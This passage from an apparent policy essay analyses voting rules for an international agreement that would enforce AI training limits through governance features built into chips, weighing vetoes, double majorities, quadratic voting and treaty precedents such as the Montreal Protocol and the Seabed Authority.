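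If all members voted on extensions by simple majority, the result would depend heavily on how votes were weighted. Under one-state-one-vote, any 97 of the 193 states could extend a ruleset or block an extension, so the developing countries could do either if they voted together. Under compute weighting, the United States could do either alone. Under the IMF's current weights, the G7 and the rest of the European Union, with 54 per cent of the votes, could extend a ruleset even if every other member objected.

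A three-month lifetime would also require each supporting government to sign at least four times a year. Some legislatures have taken years to approve an IMF quota increase, so governments would need to authorise an official in advance to sign extensions.

### What a blocking share is worth

If a vote fails and nobody extends the ruleset, the chips could keep running under the old rules, lock down, or revert to a restricted *baseline ruleset*. The table uses invented numbers to show how a large compute holder that wants looser rules and a state without AI chips that wants tighter ones might value each result. Higher numbers are better, but only numbers in the same row are comparable.

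| | Looser rules | Current rules | Tighter rules | Baseline | Lock-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large compute holder | 110 | 100 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| State without AI chips | 5 | 10 | 15 | 12 | 8 |

If the old rules continue after a failed vote, a state with a blocking share can prevent a change for the worse by refusing to sign, but it cannot bring about an improvement. The state without chips can keep 10 instead of falling to 5, and the large holder can keep 100 instead of falling to 80. Blocking may not be enough for the cautious state as training methods improve, because developers could build more dangerous models without exceeding the old limit on operations. The cautious state would then need enough votes to pass a tighter limit.

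If the chips lock down when neither a new ruleset nor an extension is approved, a state that can block both has a much stronger threat. The state without chips could refuse to sign anything except tighter rules. It might be bluffing, since it prefers the current rules to a lock-down, but it would lose only 2 if the chips locked, and the large holder would lose 100. If the large holder thought the chance of a lock-down was above 20 per cent, it would do better to accept tighter rules, which are worth 80 to it.

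The same threat would do little for the large holder, because it would be risking 100 to gain 10 and the other state would rather have a lock-down than looser rules. The large holder's position would be stronger if it had plenty of older chips that the lock-down didn't affect. The state without chips would have less leverage if its hospitals and banks relied on AI services abroad, because a lock-down would then hurt it much more than the table assumes.

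Aarne and Petrie mention that some people might welcome this kind of veto because they believe AI development should continue only with the consent of all major stakeholders. They think the lock-down would be more practical if it affected chips used for research while chips running finished models continued under a baseline.

A baseline could be almost as severe as a lock-down. Ansari describes a RAND proposal under which a chip with an expired licence would run at 1 per cent of its normal performance. Petrie and colleagues suggest a more generous baseline that would allow any computation on small clusters, and specific jobs that authorities had approved as safe, such as running a particular model. This version would also give outvoted states some protection.

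A blocking share can still be valuable under a generous baseline. The baseline halves the large holder's loss in the example, from 100 to 50, but it also makes the cautious state's threat more credible. That state prefers the baseline to the current rules, because large training runs would stop while many everyday AI services continued, so it would have no reason to back down. The large holder would still rather accept tighter rules than the baseline. It could not use its own blocking share to get looser rules, because refusing to sign would leave it with stricter ones.

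This depends on the baseline staying stricter than the ruleset it replaces. Petrie and Aarne warn that members couldn't fix a security flaw in an irrevocable fallback without the cooperation of the chips' owners, and they would need the same cooperation to tighten it. If small clusters became capable of dangerous work, members might agree on an emergency ruleset stricter than the baseline. A state that wanted looser rules would then gain by letting the emergency ruleset expire.

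## Why large compute holders resist being outvoted

An agreement that left out the United States or China would cover far fewer of the relevant chips, so both could set conditions for joining. Staying out is a realistic threat, since the United States has never joined the International Seabed Authority, partly because of the Authority's voting rules. A large compute holder would have some good reasons to fear being outvoted, though many governments would see its demand for a veto as a demand for privilege.

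### What a large holder could lose

An outvoted government could not delay a new limit, as it might under an ordinary treaty, because its companies' chips would enforce the limit once the old ruleset expired. Most of the cost would fall on a few states. If an update idled a tenth of the world's AI compute, the idle chips would be worth $60 billion in the earlier example of 20 million H100-equivalents at $30,000 each. If those chips were distributed according to Epoch AI's estimate of where compute is located, about $43 billion worth would be in the United States. Countries without AI chips would lose little directly, although some might pay more for cloud services.

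A majority could also aim a rule at one country. Aarne and Petrie imagine a ruleset that slows down a type of chip or model used mainly by one state. Other members might vote for it because of a political quarrel, or to force a leading AI developer to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie see no clear way to guarantee neutral rules, so they expect major states to insist on a veto.

A large state that loses too often can also weaken the organisation. *Reconciling power and equality* (2000) points out that such states may participate less, or use their influence behind the scenes to undo decisions. But Lockwood Payton (2010) argues that states in the voting minority push for consensus whether or not they are major powers. If votes were weighted by compute, developing countries would be in the minority and would have the same reason to ask for vetoes.

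### The cost of deciding and the cost of losing

*Voting Rules in International Organizations* (Posner and Sykes, 2014) argues that every existing voting system fails in some way either to allow efficient decisions or to protect members' legitimate interests. A higher voting threshold reduces the harm outvoted members suffer from exploitation but makes decisions harder to reach, so the best threshold minimizes these two problems combined.

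FlexHEGs would probably increase both the harm from slow decisions and the losses of outvoted states. AI develops quickly, so months of bargaining could leave a dangerous training method in use. An outvoted state could not reduce its losses by complying slowly, because the chips would enforce the new rule. It is therefore unclear whether a chip agreement should have a higher or lower voting threshold than an ordinary treaty.

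Enforcement on the chip weakens one traditional reason for requiring unanimity, which is that nobody can force a sovereign state to carry out a decision it opposed. Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli, in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, model organisations without outside enforcement and find that unanimity is often the best rule for them. With flexHEGs, a majority would depend much less on cooperation from the states it outvoted. But a state that cannot ignore a decision has more reason to demand a veto before it joins.

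According to Forethought, Posner and Sykes predict that groups of similar states will adopt less demanding voting rules. A chip agreement would include both the United States and countries with no AI chips, so by this reasoning its members would want a high voting threshold.

Posner and Sykes suggest that *quadratic voting* could in theory solve the problem. Members would buy votes on each proposal, and *v* votes would cost *v*², so 10 votes would cost 100 and 20 would cost 400. If an extra vote has a chance *p* of changing the result, it is worth *pg* to a member with *g* at stake. For a member who already has *v* votes, one more costs about 2*v*, so the member stops buying when 2*v* = *pg*, or *v* = *pg*/2. If *p* is about the same for everyone, members buy votes in proportion to their stakes.

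In the earlier example of a training limit, one holder would lose 60 units and 100 other states would gain 1 each. The holder would buy 60 times as many votes as each of the others, and the limit would pass by 100 to 60. If the others gained only half a unit each, it would fail by 60 to 50. Both results are right because the side with more at stake in total wins. Governments don't have to declare their stakes because the number of votes they buy shows them, and exaggerating would mean paying for extra votes.

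Rich states could afford more votes, however, and the pricing would encourage cheating. If one vote costs 1, the holder pays 3,600 for its 60 votes, while 60 friendly governments could buy one vote each for a total of 60. Bribing them would be much cheaper for the holder. Posner and Sykes concede that the system may be too new or unusual for states to adopt soon.

### Deciding whether to join

A simple test shows what a large holder would have to weigh. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let *B* be what the state gains from limits on everyone else, *q* the chance that a harmful change passes over its objection, and *L* what it would lose from that change. The state joins if

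*B* > *qL*

If *B* is 10 and *L* is 50, the state joins only if *q* is below 20 per cent, where *q* is the chance over the whole life of the agreement. Over ten years, a 2 per cent yearly chance adds up to about 18 per cent, so the state would join, but a 3 per cent yearly chance adds up to about 26 per cent, so it would refuse.

A veto would reduce *q* almost to zero. But the state would be unlikely to be the only one with a veto, and other states' vetoes would make it harder to pass the limits it wanted, so *B* would fall too. The table compares three possible rules, with *L* still at 50.

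| Voting rule | *B* | *q* | *qL* | *B* − *qL* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 10 | 30% | 15 | −5 |
| Supermajority | 8 | 5% | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Vetoes for five states | 3 | 0% | 0 | 3 |

Here the state does best under the supermajority rule, even though it might be outvoted. It would prefer the vetoes if it thought the chance of a harmful change under that rule was more than 10 per cent, or if *L* were much larger. A government that expects AI to decide its military position may think the possible loss so great that even a 1 per cent chance of it is too high.

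### States that can leave and states that cannot

How much a state would lose depends partly on how long it would be stuck with the harmful rule. States that can make AI chips could leave gradually by producing chips without flexHEGs. Suppose a state would lose 10 units a year under the rule for five years, or 50 in all. If it could replace its restricted chips after two years, it would lose only 20. With *B* at 10, it could then accept a *q* of up to 50 per cent, whereas an importer that had to wait the full five years could accept only 20 per cent.

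The states that could best withstand being outvoted are therefore also the ones that can most easily refuse to take that risk. An importer that can buy only chips with the ruleset might as well join and get whatever vote it can.

Ordinary treaties often deal with this problem by letting members leave. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans found that, among organisations states created between 1945 and 2014, exit clauses were more common where members decided by weighted or majority voting than where they needed unanimity. They suggest that weak states see a right to leave as insurance against later changes. With flexHEGs, leaving the treaty would not remove the rules from a country's chips.

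The designers could let a departing state's own key release the chips on its territory after a year's notice. But this would also let the largest holders escape every limit, and each chip would need a reliable way to establish its location. Aarne and Petrie mention the opposite possibility, that members could deliberately spread the chip supply chain so that no state or bloc could make advanced chips alone. This would make the agreement harder to leave and make large holders more reluctant to join.

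Aarne and Petrie also model whether a state that has joined would later break the rules and race for the lead. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1. *W* is the value of winning the race, *d* is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, and *p* is the chance that the first state to break the rules wins if there is no catastrophe. That state gains by breaking the rules if *W*(1 − *d*)*p* is greater than 1. If *W* is 1.5 and *d* is 10 per cent, *p* must be above 74 per cent. If *W* is 2 and *d* is the same, *p* must be above about 56 per cent.

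The two sides in their model are evenly matched, which may not be true of the United States and China. Suppose the leading state thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning without any agreement. With *W* at 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe, *d*, at 10 per cent, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08, and the state would rather race than join. If it thought the chance of catastrophe was 20 per cent, racing would be worth only 0.96. A veto would not change either figure, so the leading state's view of the danger may matter more than its vote.

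### What vetoes would cost the other members

When every approver must sign, the one most willing to accept risk sets the level of safety, and adding approvers makes it more likely that at least one is very tolerant of risk. If each approver has an independent 10 per cent chance of rejecting a limit that the world needs, three approvers would all sign 73 per cent of the time, five would all sign 59 per cent of the time, and ten would all sign 35 per cent of the time.

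A state can also use a veto to get something unrelated. Sweden applied to join NATO in May 2022 and needed every member's approval, which Turkey withheld until January 2024. A few days after Turkey approved the application, the US government approved a $23 billion sale of F-16 fighter jets to Turkey. If a chip agreement had five approvers, any of them could bargain this way over an update it did not object to.

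Vetoes are hardest to defend when one state is becoming too powerful. If a country's AI systems were about to give it a decisive military advantage, it would surely veto a limit that slowed them down. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie accept that letting a supermajority overrule a single state could be desirable.

Aarne and Petrie also describe a different kind of veto that could help prevent such an imbalance. States would have to approve each other's most advanced training runs, so countries that were behind could refuse to let the leader continue. Aarne and Petrie don't expect countries to use this veto regularly, but they think it would give those behind leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology. The leader would have little reason to agree to this arrangement unless it feared that its rivals might otherwise attack.

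### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

Aarne and Petrie suggest that states might accept a supermajority's power over any one of them if they were uncertain enough about which of them it would be used against. This is a reasonable argument for states with similar prospects. Suppose one of five states will become dominant, and each is equally likely to be that state. Each then has a 20 per cent chance of being restrained by the supermajority and an 80 per cent chance of being protected by it. Accepting the rule makes sense for all of them unless being restrained would harm a state more than four times as much as being protected would help it.

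A state that puts its own chance of dominance at 80 per cent would accept the rule only if protection would benefit it more than four times as much as restraint would harm it. The argument might therefore persuade Japan or India but not the United States, whose consent matters more.

The United States might be less sure what its position will be in the distant future. Its share of Intelsat fell from 61 per cent to 19 per cent in about three decades. A government that refuses to be outvoted today might therefore agree to a voting rule that takes effect in fifteen years. But the rule would be of little use if the most dangerous developments in AI came before then.

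### Protections short of a veto

Members could try to make losing a vote less harmful, for example by guaranteeing a generous baseline ruleset, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights. They think it would make voting without vetoes more acceptable, since a state that disliked a new ruleset could fall back on the baseline. The baseline would protect many universities and businesses. But large holders care most about frontier research, and Aarne and Petrie expect them to reject any rule that could shut them out of it indefinitely. They also think a baseline would be very hard to build into early flexHEGs.

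Limits on future rules could protect larger training runs. For example, the chips could reject any update that set the training limit below 10²⁴ operations. If this floor halved the most that the state in the earlier test could lose, from 50 to 25, the state would join at any *q* below 40 per cent instead of 20. But the floor would remain even if better training methods made smaller runs dangerous. A majority could also get round it by leaving the limit alone and requiring safety checks so slow that nobody could finish a large run.

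A ban on discrimination would not reliably protect a country from targeted rules. A chip could easily reject an update that named a country, but a majority could usually write a rule that affected only one country without naming it. For example, a rule against chips with fast memory but limited processing speed would stop Nvidia's H20, made for the Chinese market, but not the H100.

Trade negotiators have also written rules that single out a country without naming it. In the early 1900s, Germany gave a lower tariff to mountain cattle raised at least 300 metres above sea level that spent a month each year grazing above 800 metres. Swiss cattle could qualify, but Dutch cattle could not. An independent panel could judge whether a proposed AI rule was aimed at one state, and the chips could require the panel's signature before accepting the change. The members would then have to agree on who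 sat on the panel and wait for its decision even in an emergency.

A ratchet, under which updates can only loosen limits, would protect holders from new restrictions but leave members unable to respond to new dangers. It wouldn't fully prevent discrimination either, because a majority could loosen the limits only for the kinds of models its own members use. A holder still under the old limits could then fall behind without facing any new restriction.

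Some designs would also let governments switch off particular chips by withholding an operating licence. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could accept a licence from any one of several major states, so a chip would stop only if all of those states agreed to withhold one. A country with one reliable ally among them would be safe from a targeted shutdown, but not from a harmful ruleset that applied to every chip.

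### American and Chinese positions

The United States has objected to international control of AI, whatever the voting rule. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reported. "SI", short for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI. A government with this view might refuse to join even if it had a veto.

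China has generally wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and offered to help developing countries build their AI capabilities. But supporting the UN does not commit China to obeying a majority. China has a veto in the Security Council, and the General Assembly's resolutions on AI don't bind it, so it has had to give up little for this support so far.

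The US and Chinese governments are both wary of foreign influence over their own computing, although Washington has sought more control over chips abroad. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed exploring ways to verify the location of advanced chips. Later that month, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied installing any. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). After these disputes, Beijing would probably distrust any device that let a group including the United States change the rules on its chips.

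The two governments have nevertheless begun to discuss AI risks. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), from Taiwan's United Daily News, reports that Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the first round in September 2026. Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which describe the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits and do not mention binding limits.

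Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, said the two sides should agree on what counts as a serious risk, how soon they must report an incident, and what should happen if one fails to report. It also said more countries should have a voice. Consequences for failing to report would go further than anything in the two governments' September statements.

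Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The governments planned the next round of the formal dialogue for 27 November, but it is unclear whether it took place.

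Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's confidence in America's lead makes him freer to approve such talks, but that an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Each government can refuse anything it dislikes in two-party talks, so neither has yet had to decide whether to let other states outvote it.

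## Rules that require two majorities, or consent by groups

A chip agreement could require a *double majority*, accepting a rule change only if it passed both a count by state and a count by compute. The United States could not then change a ruleset alone, as it often could under compute weighting, and a hundred states without chips could not change one if everyone who had them objected. The counting program would need only a small addition to keep two running totals as it checked the signatures and compare each with its own threshold.

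Governments have used double majorities for decades, but some of these rules leave the largest member with a veto and others do not.

### Two counts in three institutions

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) pays for environmental projects in developing countries. When governments redesigned it in 1994, donors wanted votes weighted by contributions, as at the World Bank, and developing countries wanted equal votes, as at the UN. Its founding document, the Instrument, combines the two. The GEF's council normally reaches a consensus, but if it cannot, a decision needs support from 60 per cent of the participating countries and from countries that have given 60 per cent of the contributions. Donors that have together given more than 40 per cent of the money can therefore block a decision, but no single donor has given that much.

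The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the 27 member states vote on laws, uses population as its second count. Most laws need the votes of at least 55 per cent of the states, or 15, which together must contain at least 65 per cent of the EU's people. The required share of states rises to 72 per cent if the European Commission did not propose the law, as Forethought notes. Neither the 15 smallest states, with about 14 per cent of the people, nor the five largest, with about 66 per cent, can pass a law alone.

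Germany, France and Italy together have about 47 per cent of the EU's population, far more than the 35 per cent or so needed to block a law under the population test. The EU treaty stops the three from blocking a law on their own by requiring a blocking minority to include at least four states. If only three states oppose a law, it passes even if it fails the population test. Chips count only signatures in favour, but they could apply the same rule by accepting any update signed by all but three members.

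Amending the IMF's founding treaty requires the consent of three-fifths of the members, with 85 per cent of the votes. The United States has enough votes to block an amendment alone. Any 77 of the 191 members can also block one, and the 77 smallest have under 5 per cent of the votes between them. According to Forethought, amendments at the World Bank's arm for the poorest countries need three-fifths of the members and 80 per cent of the votes. No member there has enough votes to block an amendment alone.

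In each case, the count of states protects small members if enough of them vote together. Whether the largest member has a veto depends on its share of the second count. The United States has a far larger share of the world's AI compute than any country has of the GEF's money or the EU's population.

### How the Montreal Protocol changed its second count

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once used in refrigerators and spray cans. It is probably the closest precedent for voting on a ruleset, because its members can change a numerical limit by vote and the new limit binds those who voted against it.

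The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) sets out the original voting rule, which required the parties to try for consensus first. If that failed, two-thirds of those voting could adjust the limits, provided they accounted for at least half of all the parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals. Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports, with more harmful chemicals counting for more. An adjustment normally took effect six months after the official notice.

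This second count resembled compute weighting because it gave the most influence to the countries that used the most of the chemicals the treaty restricted. The United States, the European Community and Japan used well over half of the world's CFCs in 1986, so together they could block any adjustment.

The rule lasted only a few years before the parties agreed, in London in 1990, to replace the consumption test. Under the current text, the UN Environment Programme's *Article 2*, an adjustment still needs two-thirds of the parties voting, but it must also have a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. About 147 of the 198 parties count as developing. They have more than two-thirds of the votes, but about 26 of the 51 other parties can block an adjustment, though no country can do so alone.

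The change was probably one of the concessions needed to get large developing countries to join. China and India had not yet joined, and by making CFCs for their own growing markets, they could have undone much of what other countries achieved. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records that Finland's environment minister, Kaj Bärlund, opened the London meeting by describing the provision of money and technology to developing countries as a major task. The parties created a fund for this purpose and gave the two groups equal control over it. The amendment published by UNEP also added the "transfer" of alternative technologies to the treaty's preamble, which had mentioned only research and development. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

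Rich countries had to stop consuming CFCs by 1996, while developing countries had longer. Under the old test, which counted current consumption, the rich countries' share would have fallen almost to nothing, and the countries still using CFCs would have controlled the second count. The new rule therefore protected rich countries too. If a chip agreement weighted votes by compute and required members to retire chips, the members that retired the most would likewise lose the most votes.

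The parties adjusted the limits seven times between 1990 and 2018, apparently by consensus every time, so we can't tell how the two-group rule would work in a bitter dispute. The rule may still have influenced the negotiations, since each group knew that the other could block an adjustment if it came to a vote.

The United States accepted binding adjustments to the Montreal Protocol without having a veto, which is encouraging for supporters of double majorities. But it risked less than it would with chips. Adjustments apply only to chemicals already on the list, and adding a chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Companies had also begun to develop substitutes for CFCs, while nobody has a substitute for a large training run.

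The Global South would have less leverage too. China and India won concessions in London because they could have made CFCs without anyone's permission. China has some of that leverage over chips, but most developing countries have no prospect of making advanced AI chips.

### Chambers at the Seabed Authority

A voting rule can also divide members into more than two groups. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-seabed mining outside national waters, has a 36-member Council with four *chambers*, or groups whose opposition can stop a decision. Three of the chambers have four members each: one represents large consumers of the minerals found in the seabed, one represents large investors in seabed mining, and one represents countries that export the same minerals from mines on land. The fourth contains the Council's other developing countries.

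On matters of substance, the Council needs two-thirds of the members voting, and a majority of any chamber can block the decision. Forethought describes this as requiring a majority of each chamber, but under the 1994 Agreement that created the chambers, a tie in a chamber does not block a decision. In a chamber of four, three members must oppose a decision to block it. Some matters, including the sharing of mining revenue, require consensus.

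Forethought also reports that the United States wanted weighted voting and refused to join when it got chambers instead. The later history does not fit this account well. The Reagan administration rejected the original treaty in 1982 partly because of its voting rules, but it also objected to production limits, compulsory technology transfers, and amendments that could bind the United States without its consent. The 1994 Agreement dealt with most of these complaints and reserved a seat in the consumers' chamber for the country with the largest economy, which was the United States. The Clinton administration signed the agreement that July and asked the Senate to approve it.

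The full Senate never voted on the treaty. Its foreign relations committee supported it 19–0 in 2004 and 17–4 in 2007. In 2012, 34 senators announced their opposition, just enough to block the two-thirds majority a treaty requires. They objected mainly to giving up sovereignty and paying royalties to an international body. Some opponents also complained that other countries could outvote the United States, but weighted votes alone would probably not have won them over.

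A chip agreement might have separate chambers for large compute holders, countries that supply the chip industry, other countries with AI data centres, and countries with almost no AI chips. If the holders' chamber had four members and followed the Seabed Authority's rule, the United States would need two other members to block a change, so it would presumably ask for a smaller chamber. Governments would also argue about which chamber each country belonged in, especially as countries such as India and Saudi Arabia acquired more chips.

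### A majority of states and a share of something else

Suppose a rule change needs 97 of 193 states and 65 per cent of a second count. Any 97 states could block it on the first count. The table shows who could block it on the second, using the shares of compute, GDP and IMF votes given earlier.

| Second count | Who could block a change on it |
|---|---|
| AI compute | The United States alone |
| Blended GDP | The United States and China together |
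| IMF votes | The United States and the European Union together |
| Population | China and India, probably with one more country |

A compute test would leave the United States with a veto, although it would need the votes of 96 other states to pass anything. It would keep the veto even if the test were lowered to 50 per cent, because all the other countries together have only 28 per cent of the compute. They could pass a change that the United States opposed only if the test were 28 per cent or lower. At 25 per cent they would need China, since the rest have only 18 per cent.

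China has more reason to prefer a GDP test. It could not block a change alone under either test, but with 18 per cent of GDP rather than 10 per cent of the compute, it would need fewer partners to do so. Many developing countries might also prefer GDP, because no single country would have a veto. The American government would probably reply that a GDP test offers too little protection to the country with most of the chips, because other countries could outvote it.

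The members could keep the compute test but add the EU's minimum number of opponents. If a blocking group had to include at least four states, the United States would need three partners of any size to block a change. It could probably find three friendly governments on most questions, so the rule would change the outcome only when the United States was almost completely isolated. But it would still have to persuade other governments that its objection was reasonable, or pay them to agree.

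### Letting smaller states sign as one

If a few powerful states have vetoes, smaller ones may see little reason to cooperate. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving smaller states a stake by letting a bloc of them act as a single approver. A rule change might then need signatures from the United States, China, the European Union and a bloc of 130 developing countries.

The bloc would need its own voting rule. If it decided by simple majority, 66 members would have to agree before it signed. A cryptographic method called a *threshold signature* could enforce this. Each member would hold a piece of the bloc's secret key, and any 66 pieces could produce one signature, which the chip would check like any other. The bloc could admit new members by issuing new pieces without changing the public key on the chips. But it would have to make sure members destroyed their old pieces, because 66 of those could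 still produce a valid signature.

This arrangement would give developing countries as much power to block a change as the United States has. They could stop the large holders from loosening a limit, but they could tighten one only if the United States, China and the European Union all agreed. Their bloc's veto would therefore be most useful to them if the first ruleset was strict.

Membership would also be a problem. India and Brazil might demand their own signatures, and the bloc would lose influence if they got them. A country outvoted inside the bloc would have no further way to object. Blocs can at least negotiate with each other, as they did in UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. According to Forethought, UNCTAD was the first organisation to use formal political blocs for voting, and it had a conciliation procedure for reaching a common position before a vote. Members never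 used the procedure because the blocs reached agreement informally.

### Capping the largest vote, or taking square roots

Another way to soften compute weighting is to cap each member's share of the votes, as Intelsat did at 40 per cent. If a chip agreement with 193 members set the cap at 25 per cent, the United States would give up 47 of its 72 percentage points, and the result would depend on what happened to those votes.

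If those points simply disappear, only 53 remain, and the American 25 are about 47 per cent of them, so the cap achieves much less than it seems to. If the other members receive the lost points in proportion to their compute, China's share rises from 10 per cent to almost 27. The same cap would then reduce it to 25, leaving the two countries with equal votes. The United States would strongly oppose this method, and China would have good reason to propose it. If the other 192 members divide the points equally, each gets about a quarter of a point. China then has just over 10 per cent, and the remaining countries together have about 65 per cent.

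Taking the square root of each member's size also reduces the largest votes. The usual argument for this comes from the British mathematician Lionel Penrose, who wrote about votes in the UN in 1946. Imagine that each government votes as most of its citizens wish, and that every citizen is equally likely to be for or against a proposal. In a country of *N* people, the chance that one citizen's vote decides the national result is roughly

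√(2/(π*N*))

If one country has 100 times as many people as another, each of its citizens has one-tenth the chance of deciding their country's vote. To give citizens everywhere the same influence, the larger country's vote should decide the international result ten times as often. This makes a country's voting power proportional to the square root of its population. With these weights, India would have nearly 400 votes for each of Tuvalu's, instead of the roughly 150,000 it would have if votes were proportional to population.

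Poland argued for square-root weights when EU members negotiated their present rule in 2007, but the other governments did not adopt them. One objection is that the formula assumes citizens vote independently, like coin tosses, while citizens of the same country tend to think alike. The formula therefore understates how much a large country's vote should count. The formula also concerns how often a vote is decisive, which can differ from the vote's weight.

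Penrose's argument concerns people voting in national elections, so it does not justify taking the square root of compute. Square roots could still serve as a simple compromise, reducing the American advantage over China from 7.2 to 1 to about 2.7 to 1. However, they give the same compute more votes when it is divided among more countries. If 18 other countries had 1 per cent of the compute each, the United States would have about 29 per cent of the votes. If the same compute were divided among 72 countries, with a quarter of 1 per cent each, the American share would fall to about 18 per cent. The members would therefore have to decide whether the EU counted as one holder or as 27.

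### Different thresholds for different changes

The members could also make some changes easier to pass than others. The original Montreal Protocol did this with its scheduled halving of CFC use. Cancelling the cut required two-thirds of the parties voting, representing two-thirds of the consumption. Under the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office text, a further reduction needed the same share of parties but only half of the consumption. Parties with just over a third of the consumption could therefore keep the scheduled cut in place, but blocking a further cut took parties with more than half.

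A chip agreement with the same asymmetry would favour states that worry about AI risk or have few chips to lose. Limits would tend to become stricter over time, because a majority formed after an accident could tighten them, while loosening them would take a larger one. States with many chips would want the opposite rule, or at least an end date on every new restriction. Cautious states could answer that better training methods gradually weaken any fixed limit on computing operations, so tightening has to be fairly easy to maintain the original level of safety.

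The thresholds for tightening and loosening a limit should add up to more than 100 per cent of the votes. If tightening took 40 per cent and loosening took 60, a group with 40 per cent could tighten a limit and everyone else could undo it the next day. If loosening took 65 per cent, the same group could block the others from loosening it.

A chip can check that 10²⁵ is a tighter limit than 10²⁶, but it cannot determine whether an update that lowers one limit, raises another and exempts medical research is stricter overall. The program could classify an update as tightening only if it changes numerical limits alone and raises none of them, and require the higher threshold for everything else. This would prevent a majority from hiding a favour to its own companies in a safety measure, but it would also make some sensible packages harder to pass.

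The fast track that Petrie and Aarne suggest for small changes could follow the Montreal Protocol's distinction between adjustments and amendments. A double majority could move a training limit within an agreed range, while a new kind of restriction would need the consent of every approver. Large holders would benefit most, because they could estimate before joining how much they might lose from a vote. The arrangement would be worse for states worried about unfamiliar dangers, since a new danger might well require a new kind of rule, which any approver could block.

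Speed matters most for security repairs. Members could let a simple majority of states approve a repair for 30 days, after which it would lapse unless it passed the normal vote. A majority that disguised a new limit as a repair could then enforce it only briefly. But a genuine repair would lapse on the same date, and a state with a blocking share could ask for something in return for keeping it. Letting the simple majority renew a repair once or twice would reduce that danger, but would also let a disguised limit last longer.

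### What AI treaty drafts propose

The most detailed published draft gives most states no vote. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that thinks such AI could cause human extinction. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

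An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with only the United States and China as members at first. It would decide by consensus, and either country could veto decisions of the treaty's technical body. The council could later admit other states, but since it would still decide by consensus, each new member would presumably get a veto too. That gives the United States and China a reason to admit very few.

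The other parties could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the council would not have to adopt their recommendations. Scher and colleagues comment that major revisions would need substantial support from the parties, yet under the draft an amendment takes effect once the council agrees. Two governments could therefore amend the treaty for everyone. A country that objected could leave after a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large groups of AI chips.

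Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can respond quickly, and argue that voting power should reflect which countries matter most to an AI agreement. They compare the council to the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors, which has 35 members and decides by simple or two-thirds majority, according to Forethought. The board is a good precedent for a small executive, but its majority voting makes it a poor one for giving two countries vetoes.

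Under the draft, the head of the technical body could change the limits on training immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. The threshold would therefore be very low for a temporary rule and very high for a permanent one. The official could act quickly even while the US and Chinese governments were still arguing, provided that neither vetoed the change. Both governments would have to trust the official, whom they would appoint together and could recall.

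Forethought's plan for a joint AI project would require a double majority, of votes and of founding countries, for major decisions. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, requires every party to accept an amendment before it takes effect. That protects each government's consent, but it would be far too slow for a limit that members might need to revise every few months.

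### Whether two majorities cause deadlock

The main objection to a double majority is that it makes deadlock more likely, because a proposal that wins one majority can still fail to win the other. If a proposal had an independent 80 per cent chance of winning each majority, it would win both only 64 per cent of the time. AI might advance while members argued, and the consequences of a deadlock would depend on what the chips did when the old ruleset expired.

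Defenders of a second test can reply that, without it, states that feared losing would probably ask for vetoes or a higher threshold rather than accept a single vote with a low threshold. A second test may protect these states while blocking fewer changes than vetoes or a higher threshold would. This can happen in the earlier example of four states, where A has 4 votes, B has 3, C has 2 and D has 1.

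| Rule | Groups that can pass a change | States with a veto |
|---|---|---|
| 7 votes | AB, ABC, ABD, ACD, ABCD | A |
| 7 votes and 3 states | ABC, ABD, ACD, ABCD | A |
| 8 votes | ABC, ABD, ABCD | A, B |

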